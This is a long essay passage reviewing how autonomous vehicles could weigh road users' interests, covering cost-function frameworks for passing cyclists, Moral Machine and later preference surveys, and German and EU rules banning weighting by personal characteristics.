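If the car follows the bicycle at 10 metres, both ways of overtaking score higher than following, and squeezing past scores highest. If the car drops back by 3 metres, following gets a perfect score, even if it continues for an hour. The passenger is just as late at either following distance. The passenger's function is supposed to represent efficiency, but it measures time spent close to a bicycle instead of time lost.

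The cyclist's function has a similar weakness. At the closest point, a gap of 0.5 metres scores 0.22 and a gap of 1.5 metres scores 0.27, although the first would terrify many cyclists and the second is the Highway Code minimum. Averaging over time also makes a terrifying pass look minor, because it lasts less than three of the thirty seconds.

Suryana and colleagues present the functions as examples that others can adjust, and these particular faults are easy to fix. A designer could base the passenger's score on seconds of delay and the cyclist's mainly on the sideways gap. But the designer would then have to decide how many seconds of delay lower the passenger's score as much as a close pass lowers the cyclist's. Any risk-based cost function also needs this kind of exchange rate, and interviews about which reasons matter do not provide one.

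### Claims of different strength

Ethical Valence Theory reaches a similar position from moral philosophy. In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) treat every road user as having a claim on how the vehicle behaves. A person's claim to safety is stronger if they would suffer a worse injury. Each person also has a valence, a weight that reflects how acceptable society would find it to favour them. The car settles conflicts between claims using a rule called a moral profile.

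The theory draws on the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's test of whether any individual could reasonably reject a principle. Like Scanlon, its designers don't want many small claims to add up and outweigh one person's large claim. They do let a passenger expect some loyalty from the car, which a strictly impartial theory would not, as long as this is only one consideration among others.

They describe two profiles in detail. Risk-averse altruism protects the road user with the highest valence unless the danger to the passengers is severe. Threshold egoism protects the passengers unless the danger to somebody with a higher valence is severe. Like the Munich planner, the 2020 version estimates harm from each person's change in speed and their vulnerability. It treats a crash as severe if the change in speed exceeds about 25 km/h for a pedestrian or 28 km/h for people in a frontal collision.

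In their example, a car must hit a young pedestrian, an oncoming car or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence.

| Car's speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every option severely harms whoever bears the impact. The altruist car stops protecting the pedestrian and protects its passengers, while the egoist car does the reverse. This follows from the definitions, but few people who chose an "altruist" car would expect it to run over a young person to spare its passengers. Because the labels are a poor guide to how the profiles behave, the public would need to see what each one does in a range of cases.

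The 2020 theory applied only when every available action would endanger somebody or break a traffic rule. It would not have applied behind the slow cyclist, because the car could follow. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* (2023), by four of the same researchers, extends the theory to normal driving. The planner already penalized moving closer to other road users, and the new version multiplies this penalty by a weight that depends on the other person's valence relative to the passengers'. A car should then slow down or leave more room near someone with a stronger claim.

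Suppose the car picks the option with the fewest penalty points. Closeness to the cyclist adds 1 point for following, 4 for squeezing past and 2 for crossing the line, each multiplied by the cyclist's weight. Following adds another 4 points for delay, and crossing the line adds another 5 for breaking the traffic rule. If the weight is 1, the totals are 5, 4 and 7, so the car squeezes past. If the weight is 2, they are 6, 8 and 9, so it follows. In this example, the theory protects the cyclist only if somebody has set the weight above four-thirds.

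### Finding the conflict before the car drives

Rakow and colleagues would rather deal with conflicts between values during development than have the car resolve them on the road. They define a conflict as a situation in which an agent, given what it believes, has no option that clearly serves its goals better than the others. The conflict may come from the agent's goals, beliefs or available actions, and the repair depends on which of these is the cause.

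Developers begin with rough assumptions about what people value and build a simple model of how the car and other road users interact. They search the model for situations in which values conflict, show these situations to the people affected, and revise the model based on their answers. For example, they could study cyclists' complaints about close passing by starting with a simulated car that gives little weight to cyclists' comfort and looking for passes that are legal but unpleasant. Showing cyclists the same pass in different light or on a wet road may reveal that spray and noise bother them as well as the car's closeness. The developers could then add sensors that detect signs of discomfort, disable close passes, or give less weight to saving time.

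This is a sensible way to discover reasons that no engineer thought of, and it involves the cyclists themselves. It also limits what the car may decide alone. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a car can drive safely. Rakow and colleagues add a value-aligned version, which specifies the goals the car may sacrifice for which others and when it must hand the decision to someone else. In their motorway example, the car may trade off emissions, travel time and smooth traffic on its own. But the driver has accepted only up to 20% more travel time, so the car must request instructions if it is 85% confident that the trip will exceed this limit.

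In the case of the slow cyclist, developers could let the car delay the passenger to keep a wider gap, but forbid it to cross the solid line without approval. After a minute or so, it might ask a remote operator, who may see the road better or know about a turning ahead. But if the operator has the same facts as the car, the handover only passes the moral question to someone who also needs a standard for answering it. Rakow and colleagues also require a fallback manoeuvre if no answer arrives in time, which here would presumably be to keep following the cyclist.

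### Who counts as affected

None of these designs settles who belongs on the list. The Delft simulation included a policymaker but no oncoming driver, which made sense on an empty road. Where the car can't see far ahead, an oncoming driver has as strong a reason as anyone to object to the car crossing the line. People queuing behind the car have reasons too, and one of the experts mentioned them.

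Suryana and colleagues reply that the framework can include any number of people. But suppose the oncoming driver were added and scored zero for the whole 4 seconds that the car spent over the line. With four equal weights, crossing would still score 0.95, against 0.87 for following at 10 metres. A few seconds of serious danger barely change the average, so the framework would need a floor that no one's score may fall below. The supervising program has a floor of 0.7, but a score below it only triggers a new plan and does not rule out the old one.

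Longer lists also dilute each person's influence. If a designer adds three people from the queue, who all want the car to hurry up, the cyclist's share falls from a quarter to a seventh. The original Ethical Valence Theory is better protected against this because it compares individual claims without adding them up. The 2023 version weakens that protection by including a utilitarian option that adds up everyone's weighted harm.

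### Where the numbers come from

The Delft researchers admit that their framework does not determine the right weights and that a function may misrepresent the reason behind it. For example, the policymaker in their framework becomes gradually less satisfied as the car moves further over the line, but a police officer may think the car has either broken the law or not.

*Automated Driving Without Ethics* suggests calibrating the weights against a collection of standard cases. Designers would decide what the car ought to do in each case, then search for weights that produce those results. They would fit the ethical weights first, so that the weights for comfort and performance could not cancel them out. This should make a car more consistent, and it is easier to discuss a concrete case than to say whether the weight for a cyclist should be 1.3 or 1.4. But the list of correct answers would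 then be the real moral reference, and the theory gives designers little help in writing it.

Valences raise a further problem because they can depend on almost anything a car's sensors can detect. The 2020 paper illustrates them with a ranking by age and type of road user, but acknowledges that Germany's ethics commission rejects distinctions based on age. The paper suggests that a ranking by vulnerability alone might be acceptable, though such a ranking would still give a cyclist priority over people in cars.

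### Whether a flexible profile is a standard

A critic could fairly say that a framework is not a standard if it can justify following, squeezing past or crossing the line, depending on its settings, and the designers partly agree. Evans and colleagues say that they aim to accommodate a range of moral positions rather than define what morality requires, and that no single profile will resolve the matter for good. They describe the choice of profile as an entry point for human control. Suryana and colleagues likewise say that their framework reveals the tensions involved in breaking traffic rules but does not endorse breaking them.

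These replies are honest, but somebody still has to supply the moral reference. Rakow and colleagues face the same difficulty when they ask how often a car may disregard a value before it counts as misaligned. One possibility they mention is a pattern, such as putting the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance travelled. A similar pattern for cyclists' comfort would let a car frighten 49 cyclists out of 100.

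The tracking condition still rules out some behavior. A car that left every cyclist the same narrow gap, whether they were riding steadily, wobbling or towing a child, would fail it under any reasonable choice of weights. So would a car that tailgated a cyclist for ten minutes because its software didn't represent the cyclist's discomfort. But the condition gives no basis for choosing between two cars that both respond to the cyclist and differ only in how much.

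The tracing condition matters most here because it requires a person who can answer for the weights. *Automated Driving Without Ethics* maintains that responsibility stays with the people who design, make and deploy a machine, because the machine has no understanding of the values it affects. They should also review the profiles as laws and public expectations change. A company that could revise its profile whenever it liked would face no real constraint, so it would need to publish the profile in advance and justify each change.

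### What an outsider could check

Suryana and colleagues argue that regulators could use their scores when approving a vehicle, without seeing its source code. A regulator could check whether the chosen trajectory fits the declared weights, or work backwards from the trajectory to the weights that might have produced it. Working backwards gives only a rough answer, since a wide range of weights can lead to the same manoeuvre, but observing the vehicle in many different situations would narrow the range. The regulator would also have to choose the scoring functions, because if each company wrote its own, a car that passed cyclists with half a metre to spare could still score highly.

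After a complaint, investigators need a record of the circumstances. Rakow and colleagues point out that a log of speeds and distances may not show why a cyclist felt intimidated if the cause was spray from a wet road. They recommend using such complaints to decide what else the car should record.

International guidance is much less demanding. The International Organization for Standardization's *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), or ISO 39003, covers ethical considerations in the design of autonomous vehicles. Its topics include lane changes, the protection of other road users and unavoidable collisions. It sets no requirements for the outcomes of a car's decisions and offers no guidance on method. Manufacturers can choose to "self-certify" that they addressed the necessary considerations during design. The guidance applies only to vehicles that can drive themselves anywhere a human could,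 so it does not cover robotaxis that work only in certain areas.

A checklist like this may stop a company from forgetting cyclists altogether. But a company whose cars always follow cyclists and one whose cars always squeeze past them could both certify themselves, as long as each had considered the question. A cyclist would learn more from a test on a closed track, in which an independent examiner changed one reason at a time. The examiner could make a dummy cyclist wobble, wet the road or tell the car that its passenger was late, and measure how much the gap and the waiting time changed. If the gap shrank whenever the passenger was in a hurry, the examiner would know, regardless of the maker's certification, that the car was tracking the passenger's reasons.

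## What surveys of moral preferences show and what they can justify

Several of the standards above depend on numbers that no theory or law supplies, and designers often get them from surveys. The Munich planner's tests used weights from an online questionnaire, and the proposed vote among learned preferences relies on answers from the Moral Machine website. Using surveys this way assumes that people have fairly steady views about how a car should treat others, and that a survey can measure them. If the answers change with the wording of the question, whoever writes the question helps to set the moral reference.

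### How the Moral Machine worked

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, describe the largest of these surveys. From June 2016, visitors to its website saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. One group would die if the car stayed on course and another if it swerved, and the visitor clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas. More than two million people in 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

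The dilemmas varied nine factors. Six concerned who was in danger: humans or pets, more or fewer characters, younger or older people, women or men, fitter or less fit people, and people of higher or lower social status. The other three were whether the car had to swerve, whether the people were passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. Each group had one to five characters from a set of 20, which included a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a cat. Combining these factors and characters allowed about 26 million dilemmas.

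For each factor, the researchers calculated how much it changed a group's chance of survival. For age, the effect is

$$\Delta P = \frac{\text{younger groups spared}}{\text{younger groups shown}} - \frac{\text{older groups spared}}{\text{older groups shown}}$$

The software varied the other features at random, so they should balance out across millions of decisions. The result for age was 0.49. A younger group always faced an older one in these dilemmas, so the two shares add up to 1. Visitors therefore spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%.

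Age was one of the three strongest factors, along with saving humans rather than pets and saving more characters rather than fewer. The preference for staying on course was among the weakest, with an effect of 0.06, so visitors kept the car on course about 53% of the time.

### What the averages hide

An effect of 0.49 doesn't show how many people think age should matter. Suppose that 49% of visitors always saved the younger group, while the other 51% ignored age and so saved it half the time. The younger group would then survive in 74.5% of the dilemmas (49% plus half of 51%), even though most visitors wanted a car that ignores age. The result would be the same if every visitor had a moderate preference for the young, in which case nobody would want such a car.

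The size of an effect also depends on which dilemmas people see. In their supplementary material, Awad and colleagues mention a small set of dilemmas between similar groups, such as women against women, which they left out of the main results. They expected that giving these dilemmas equal weight would halve five of the effects, including the one for age. When two young groups face each other, one survives whatever the visitor thinks about age, so such dilemmas pull the survival rate of young groups towards 50%. The effects of staying on course and of crossing legally would rise. The ranking of the nine factors therefore reflects the researchers' choice of dilemmas as well as the visitors' moral views.

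The same thing would happen in a survey about overtaking. Suppose that 20% of people would cross the solid line to pass a slow cyclist after a one-minute delay and 80% would do so after five minutes. If half the questions mentioned each delay, average support for crossing would be 50%. If nine in ten questions mentioned the short delay, it would be 26%. If a planner learned only the average, its behavior would depend partly on how often the questionnaire mentioned each delay.

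### Who answered, and where

Visitors to the Moral Machine website chose to take part, so they did not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues accept this but think the visitors resembled the connected, technically minded people most likely to use driverless cars early. That is a poor defence for a survey about public roads, because many of the people at risk will never buy or hire such a car.

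About 493,000 visitors also answered questions about their age, gender, income, education, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences. Women favoured female characters more than men did, for example, but men favoured them too. So the direction of the results probably doesn't depend on having too many visitors of one age or income, although visitors could still differ from everyone else.

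The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their results and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The clusters differed mainly in the strength of their preferences. The Eastern countries favoured the young much less than the others did, and the Southern countries had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

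These clusters are a rough guide at best. The researchers rescaled the nine effects before comparing countries, so differences in weak preferences counted as much as differences in strong ones. Results for the smallest samples are also imprecise. If 100 people each completed one session, they would judge roughly 200 dilemmas about age, and the estimated effect could easily be wrong by 0.12 in either direction.

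Some national differences follow social conditions. Visitors from countries with greater economic inequality distinguished more sharply between people of high and low status, and those from countries with weaker rule of law were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues regard such patterns as a sign that the data are reliable, and the patterns are good evidence that visitors weren't clicking at random. But they are also a reason not to copy the answers into cars. If living with inequality leads people to value a homeless person's life less, a car that followed their preferences would add to the inequality.

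The website also offered three classic trolley dilemmas without a self-driving car. In 2020 members of the same team published *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, which reported both similarities and differences in responses to trolley dilemmas.

Researchers have reproduced many of the Moral Machine's results using the same kind of question. In *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles*, Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann had 34 people watch a supposed artificial intelligence decide dilemmas of this kind while electrodes recorded their brain activity. The study reproduced most of the original findings about people's choices. This shows that the method gives consistent results, though it could still be measuring the wrong thing.

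### An option to treat people equally

Visitors to the Moral Machine could not say that a car should ignore age or sex. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested how much this mattered with 2,352 people from samples designed to resemble the British and American populations. About half had to choose, for example, between cars that would kill men to save women and cars that would kill women to save men. The rest could also choose a car that would treat both equally.

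When people had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% chose equal treatment when that was an option. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer.

In these more representative samples, people without the equality option gave nearly the same answers as the Moral Machine's visitors, and people with it gave very different ones. This suggests that self-selection is not the main problem, at least in these two countries.

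Bigman and Gray also ask what would have happened if the website had made people choose between Black and white pedestrians. The totals might have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that people want racist cars. When Bigman and Gray asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be allowed on the road, 89.9% preferred one that based its decisions only on features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also used age, gender and status.

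In a published reply, Awad and colleagues point out that the word "kill" appeared in the first two options but not in the option to treat people equally. That option could equally well have been described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had already tested a more neutral wording with 843 Americans, in which the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose equal treatment on gender, fitness and status, but its share fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On lawfulness, 53.1% now preferred to save people who obeyed the law.

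The reply also argues that visitors who wanted a car to ignore age could have ignored it themselves when choosing. If all of them had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared, but if only half had, it would still have been large, as the earlier calculation shows.

Awad and colleagues have better evidence in previously unpublished data from the website. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor, with the middle position meaning that the factor should make no difference. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the middle was the most common position for gender and fitness, but not for age. Visitors' decisions had favoured people of high status, but they set the sliders in favour of equality. However, each slider started roughly where the visitor's earlier decisions had put it, which may have pulled the answers towards those decisions.

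### What equal treatment would mean

A car instructed to treat people equally still needs a rule for deciding whom to hit if, for example, it must hit either a man or a woman. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, distinguish this rule from the demand for impartiality, which only specifies what the car must ignore. A car could be impartial by staying on course, choosing at random or alternating between the two groups.

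In one study, 102 people considered dilemmas about age, gender and status. Each time, they could save one person, save the other or adopt an impartial rule. Staying on course was the most popular rule, chosen in 76% of the dilemmas that offered it, compared with 67% for random choice and 61% for alternation.

The table compares this study with Bigman and Gray's two surveys. It gives the share of people who chose the impartial option.

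| Description of the impartial option | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Treat both groups equally | 97.9% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to save and kill without considering personal features | 92.6% | 61.1% |
| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 89.5% | 41.2% |

Hardly anyone wants a car to consider gender, however researchers ask the question. Opinion about age is much less settled, and support for ignoring it falls from more than three-quarters to well under half as the description becomes more specific. Differences between the samples may explain some of the drop, and a sample of 102 people is small. But the drop makes sense, because people can approve of "treat both equally" as a principle without picturing the child who dies as a result.

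Staying on course looks unimportant in the Moral Machine and popular in the later study because the two studies measured different things. Moral Machine respondents weighed it against saving children or several extra people. In the later study, people who didn't want to compare the victims at all used it as a tie-breaker. A person can consistently think that staying on course matters little when more lives are at stake but is still the best way to choose between two individuals.

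Even as a tie-breaker, survey evidence has limits. Paulo and colleagues imagine a car about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve to save either one, but if it stays on course, both die. An impartial car should surely rule out the option that kills both, then choose at random between the other two. A planner would need such combinations of rules, but few surveys cover them.

### Virtual reality, text and time pressure

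Another worry is that people who click on drawings at home might decide differently at the wheel. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues tested this in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019), using two experiments with dilemmas about which of two obstacles a car should spare.

In the first experiment, 43 people wore a virtual-reality headset and had about four seconds to decide. Another 42 used an ordinary screen with no time limit. Both groups saw some dilemmas as realistic road scenes from the driver's seat and others as text. In the second experiment, all 93 participants wore the headset, and the researchers cut the time for some decisions to between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds.

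The answers were similar throughout. Participants saved children about 90% of the time, elderly people about 10% and women about 60%. In the second experiment, the realistic scenes made people somewhat more willing to save elderly people, perhaps because the animated figures didn't look very old. Severe time pressure weakened the preferences about age, probably in part because people misread the scene or pressed the wrong button.

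Most participants were students in their early twenties, so the percentages are weak evidence of what the public thinks. But the comparison between methods is informative, because each person judged both text and realistic scenes. It doesn't support the idea that the Moral Machine's results come from its cartoon-like drawings. The headset scenes also lacked an impartial option, and adding one changes people's answers far more than adding realism does.

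Tolmeijer and colleagues changed several features at once. They presented eight dilemmas from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, gave some people only 15 seconds to answer, and let everyone answer "no preference". They conclude that such changes lead to different outcomes and that researchers should be careful about generalising from any one version. Their findings conflict less with the virtual-reality results than they seem to, because their survey changed the available answers as well as the presentation.

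### When nobody knows the outcome

Like other trolley cases, the Moral Machine's dilemmas leave out uncertainty, and the car can't brake. Björn Meder and colleagues studied people's choices under uncertainty, with and without known probabilities. According to Tolmeijer and colleagues' summary of the results, people preferred the car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop, even when another action had a better expected outcome. Their preferences varied more when they knew the probabilities.

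The preference for braking in lane is easy to defend. Braking this way is predictable, endangers no one new, and reduces the harm if the car has misjudged the situation. It also follows the rule, described earlier, that a careful driver should not shift a danger onto an uninvolved person. But people may prefer it only because driving instructors taught it to them, and a habit suited to human reactions isn't necessarily best for a car that can calculate a safe swerve in a fraction of a second.

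Tolmeijer and colleagues designed scenarios in which the car could not make an emergency stop, because people might otherwise have chosen it every time. The Moral Machine also ruled out stopping, by having the car's brakes fail. Removing the most popular answer is a reasonable way to study how people compare victims, but the results then apply only to the rare cases in which the car can't stop.

### Sharing risk in ordinary traffic

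Krügel and Uhl asked about everyday driving instead. In their German experiment, each participant saw a self-driving car between two other road users and moved it left or right in 99 small steps. The overall chance of a collision was tiny and lowest in the middle of the lane. Moving closer to one side made a collision on that side more likely, and any collision would kill everyone involved.

On average, people moved the car away from the vehicle with more occupants, accepting a slightly higher chance of a crash in return for a less deadly one. If they had cared only about avoiding collisions, they would have left the car in the middle. When the other vehicle had one occupant, each additional person in the fuller vehicle shifted the car's position by about two steps.

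Participants who imagined themselves inside the self-driving car chose nearly the same positions as those who imagined it empty. This differs from the surveys in which people approved of self-sacrificing cars but didn't want to buy one. Krügel and Uhl suggest that people are more generous when they will probably survive, just as someone might enter a burning building to save a child if they had a fair chance of getting out. The explanation is plausible, but participants risked nothing by being generous in an imagined scenario, and none of them was choosing a car to buy.

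The experiment also shows how hard it is to ask the public about risk. Of the 4,104 people who began, only 1,807 answered both comprehension questions correctly, and the researchers excluded the rest. Excluding them makes the results better evidence of considered opinion but less representative of the population, and a government consulting the public could hardly ignore more than half of the replies.

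In some versions, a cyclist replaced the car on the right. When there were four or five people in the car on the left, participants gave the cyclist more room than they had given a lone motorist. They can't have been allowing for the cyclist's fragility, because every crash in the scenarios killed everyone involved. Krügel and Uhl suggest that the extra room could be justified because cyclists pose little danger to others.

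A later experiment with almost 11,000 people in eight countries did not support that explanation (Krügel and Uhl, 2025, *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*). In every country, participants gave cyclists no more protection than their greater vulnerability would explain. Most participants in each country again considered both how likely a crash was and how severe it would be, and they balanced the two in nearly the same way across countries. Krügel and Uhl conclude that the world could agree more easily on how to share everyday risks than on whom to save in a crash.

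These experiments come much closer to a planner's task than the Moral Machine does. They support the modest conclusion that people want a car to consider severity as well as probability. They don't provide weights for a planner, because a shift of two steps has meaning only on the experiment's scale. None of the participants' choices saved time, so the results can help decide how much room a car should leave a cyclist, but not how long it should wait behind one.

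### Judging everyday decisions

Trolley cases also leave out the driver's character. According to the agent-deed-consequence model, people judge an action by who did it and why, whether it followed the rules, and how it turned out. *Morality on the road* (2025) tested this with short written stories about everyday traffic. In one, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school approaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident.

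The 274 participants all had at least a master's degree in philosophy. Each judged two stories, so each of the 16 versions received about 34 judgements. The driver's character, the rule and the outcome each affected how acceptable participants found the behaviour. Whether participants leaned towards virtue ethics, deontology or utilitarianism had no detectable effect on how much weight they gave each factor.

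If people with opposing moral theories judge everyday driving alike, regulators may not need to settle the theoretical dispute before writing rules for it. But the evidence that they do is thin. Only 37 participants fell into the deontological group, so a real difference could easily have gone undetected.

Building all three parts of the model into a car would also be a mistake. Participants judged the same decision at a yellow light more harshly when it led to an accident, but a planner has to decide before the outcome occurs. The parent's character may affect how much we blame the parent, but it doesn't change how dangerous it is to speed up. A survey designed to study how people judge a driver afterwards gives only indirect guidance on what to tell a car to do.

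In *A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues (2025) first ask which moral attributes a car should consider. They want to identify these attributes clearly because frameworks that rely on a single ethical theory lead to conflicting results and miss much of how people reason. It is sensible to start with this question. The Moral Machine could measure the importance of nine factors very precisely, but it could not have shown that cyclists dislike spray from a wet road, because spray wasn't one of those factors.

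The choice of respondents may matter too. Several of the experts whom Suryana and colleagues interviewed would have let a car cross double lines to pass a cyclist, whereas the public in the Ethical Roads survey leaned strongly against letting a bus do so. The two groups answered very different questions, however, so their answers do not show that experts care less about the law. Researchers would have to ask both groups the same question to isolate the effect of expertise.

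### Language models as respondents

Some researchers have put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended an earlier test of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 to a much wider range of models, including several versions from OpenAI. The earlier test's models date from 2023, so their answers are now mainly of historical interest.

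Even with the newest models, it isn't clear that agreement with people would be desirable. A model that matched the Moral Machine's averages would spare executives over homeless people, a preference that visitors rejected when they set their sliders. Those averages also change with the mix of dilemmas. A more useful test would check whether a model ignores gender and status however the question is phrased, and whether its answers about risk stay the same when irrelevant details change.

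Such tests matter for cars that use a language model to interpret unusual scenes, but they cannot replace surveys of people. A model may predict what cyclists would say about a close pass, but it has no experience of cycling in traffic, and a favorable output from it does not give cyclists a say in the risks they bear.

### Critics of the Moral Machine

Krügel reviews several reasons philosophers give for not using surveys of moral preferences to guide the design of cars. Sven Nyholm objects that a survey collects preferences, whereas ethics needs arguments for and against each option. Björn Lundgren warns that the preferences may be immoral, for example racist. Others argue that reactions to artificial stories don't carry over to real situations, and that people's views will change once they have experience with driverless cars.

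The last objection is now easier to test. Awad and colleagues described their data as a baseline from before autonomous cars were on the road, and predicted that views might change once real people died. Robotaxis have since driven many millions of miles, so researchers could compare the answers of people who regularly ride in them or cycle next to them with the answers of people who never have. If the answers differ greatly, the 2018 results would be a poor guide for today's regulators.

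Tolmeijer and colleagues think the attention paid to these dilemmas is harmful because it gives the public and non-technical researchers a false idea of what driverless cars face on the road. Potential buyers may see crash dilemmas as the most important problem to solve, although routine choices about speed and distance affect far more people. The researchers recommend asking instead which behaviour people find unacceptable, since agreement on the right solution is unattainable.

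"The Moral Machine experiment" makes a more modest claim than many critics suppose. It says that public preferences "should not necessarily be the primary arbiter of ethical policy". It argues that policymakers should know what the public expects, because people may otherwise refuse to buy the cars or tolerate them on the road. If a government decides that cars must not favour children, for instance, it should be ready to explain that decision when a car kills a child. The paper also expresses the hope that the experiment will encourage governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

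This is a fair reply to the charge that they wanted a website to decide who dies, but a weaker reply to the charge that the results mislead. An official who read only the 2018 paper would expect the public to clearly want cars to favour the young. The official would prepare a quite different explanation after reading the later surveys, in which most people prefer to ignore age when the question mentions equality, and opinion is divided when it mentions a particular rule.

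Other researchers are sometimes more ambitious. In *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) reused data from the American surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues to derive principles for autonomous vehicles. Under these principles, cars should protect law-abiding people, the majority and children, with priorities that depend on the situation. They suggest that the principles could provide a code of conduct. But they infer what cars should do directly from what people chose in a questionnaire, without asking whether people would choose the same way if the question were different. Support for protecting the majority would probably persist, but support for protecting children might not.

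### What a regulator could build on

The surveys are most useful for ruling things out. People reject distinctions based on gender or status in nearly every study that gives them the option, and ethical arguments also oppose such distinctions. A regulator who banned them could be confident of public support. The preference for saving more people is also fairly secure, since it appears in forced choices, on the sliders, in Bigman and Gray's surveys and in the experiments on lane position. But this doesn't show that a car may kill a bystander to save a larger group, because few of these studies examined whether it matters how a person comes to be in danger.

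Surveys are much weaker as a source of exact weights. A planner needs a specific weight, such as counting a cyclist's risk twice rather than three times as much as a minute's delay, and no preference in these studies is stable enough to supply one. A survey average would be precise, but much of that precision would come from the sample size rather than from the clarity of respondents' views.

Better surveys could narrow the gap. For the cyclist case, researchers could add the facts about risk and delay that the Ethical Roads question left out, ask some people to imagine being the cyclist and others the passenger, and randomly vary the wording and the length of the delay. If most people in both roles stopped wanting the car to wait at about the same point, regardless of the wording, a regulator would have a figure worth using. If that point moved from one minute to ten when a few words changed,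 the regulator would have to choose a figure on other grounds and defend it to the cyclists.

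## Whether a vehicle may weigh one person against another

Germany asked a panel of experts, rather than the public, what a vehicle may consider when it cannot avoid harming someone. A former constitutional court judge chaired the panel, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. Its members included philosophers, lawyers, a bishop, a consumer advocate and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. The commission published 20 rules in *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (June 2017), and parts of two of them have since entered German law.

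### The German rules

The commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas, for example by fitting better brakes or keeping vehicles to roads they can handle. Rules 7 to 9 cover the cases that remain.

Under Rule 7, a vehicle must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission recognized that this could go wrong, for example if hitting a road tanker caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because engineers can implement it and it should reduce harm in most cases. When no person is at risk, the commission would protect highly developed animals ahead of ordinary property. In May 2026, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as "other road users" in the UN's global rules. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), some experts asked whether vehicles would then have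 to respond to insects, and the group postponed the discussion to July.

Under Rule 8, nobody can program a choice between one human life and another in a way that is beyond ethical question. A driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully in German law, but a court may find the driver not culpable in the circumstances. The commission doubted that programmers could turn such after-the-fact judgements into general instructions.

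Rule 9 is the most specific. In an unavoidable accident, it prohibits "any distinction based on personal features", such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, though "general programming to reduce the number of personal injuries may be justifiable". The rule also bars people involved in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who are not involved.

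The ban on offsetting victims seems to contradict the permission to reduce injuries. The commission reconciles them by distinguishing the time before a crash from the crash itself. When engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be, so a program that lowers everyone's risk equally is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it eventually harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which protects the whole population but injures a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

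However, the commission holds that once particular people are in danger, sacrificing one to save others treats that person as a mere instrument. The commission follows a 2006 ruling by Germany's Federal Constitutional Court against a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked passenger plane.

### Where the commission was divided

The members could not fully agree on what a vehicle should do when several people are already in imminent danger and it can save only some of them. The report suggests that choosing the course that leads to the fewest deaths would be reasonable. But it acknowledges that the discussion did not reach a satisfactory conclusion and recommends further study.

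Suppose a car skids on ice and will hit either one pedestrian or three, depending on how it steers. The commission was divided over cases like this, where everyone is already in danger. If instead the car is sliding towards the three and can avoid them only by mounting the pavement and killing someone there, the ban on offsetting applies.

A planner would need a precise definition of "already in danger" to tell these cases apart. One definition would count everyone the car might hit if it braked in its lane. That would protect the person on the pavement, but it would make braking in lane the moral baseline, a choice the commission did not discuss.

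### From ethics rules to law

The German government put part of Rules 7 and 9 into a bill in March 2021. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021) requires autonomous vehicles to have an accident-avoidance system that is designed to prevent and reduce harm and gives human life the highest priority. If every option endangers human life, the system may apply no further weighting based on personal characteristics ("keine weitere Gewichtung anhand persönlicher Merkmale"). The official explanation cites the commission and repeats its examples of age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. A later paper from the Deutscher Bundestag gives the date of the resulting act as 12 July 2021.

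The bill's accident provisions contain neither the ban on offsetting victims nor the protection of uninvolved people. But according to the bill's explanation, any rule on dilemmas must respect the constitutional guarantees of human dignity and life, so a court might still forbid offsetting on that basis.

The EU adopted similar wording a year later. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) prohibits "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans" when a system faces an unavoidable risk to human life. It adds that the protection of people outside the vehicle "shall not be subordinated" to that of people inside, and that the vehicle's strategy for avoiding or mitigating a collision "should" take account of road users' vulnerability.

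These provisions are still in force. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended other parts of the regulation, mainly to allow unlimited production of cars that park themselves. According to its preamble, driverless vehicles had entered the market under a scheme limited to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. The European rules have therefore governed only small fleets so far.

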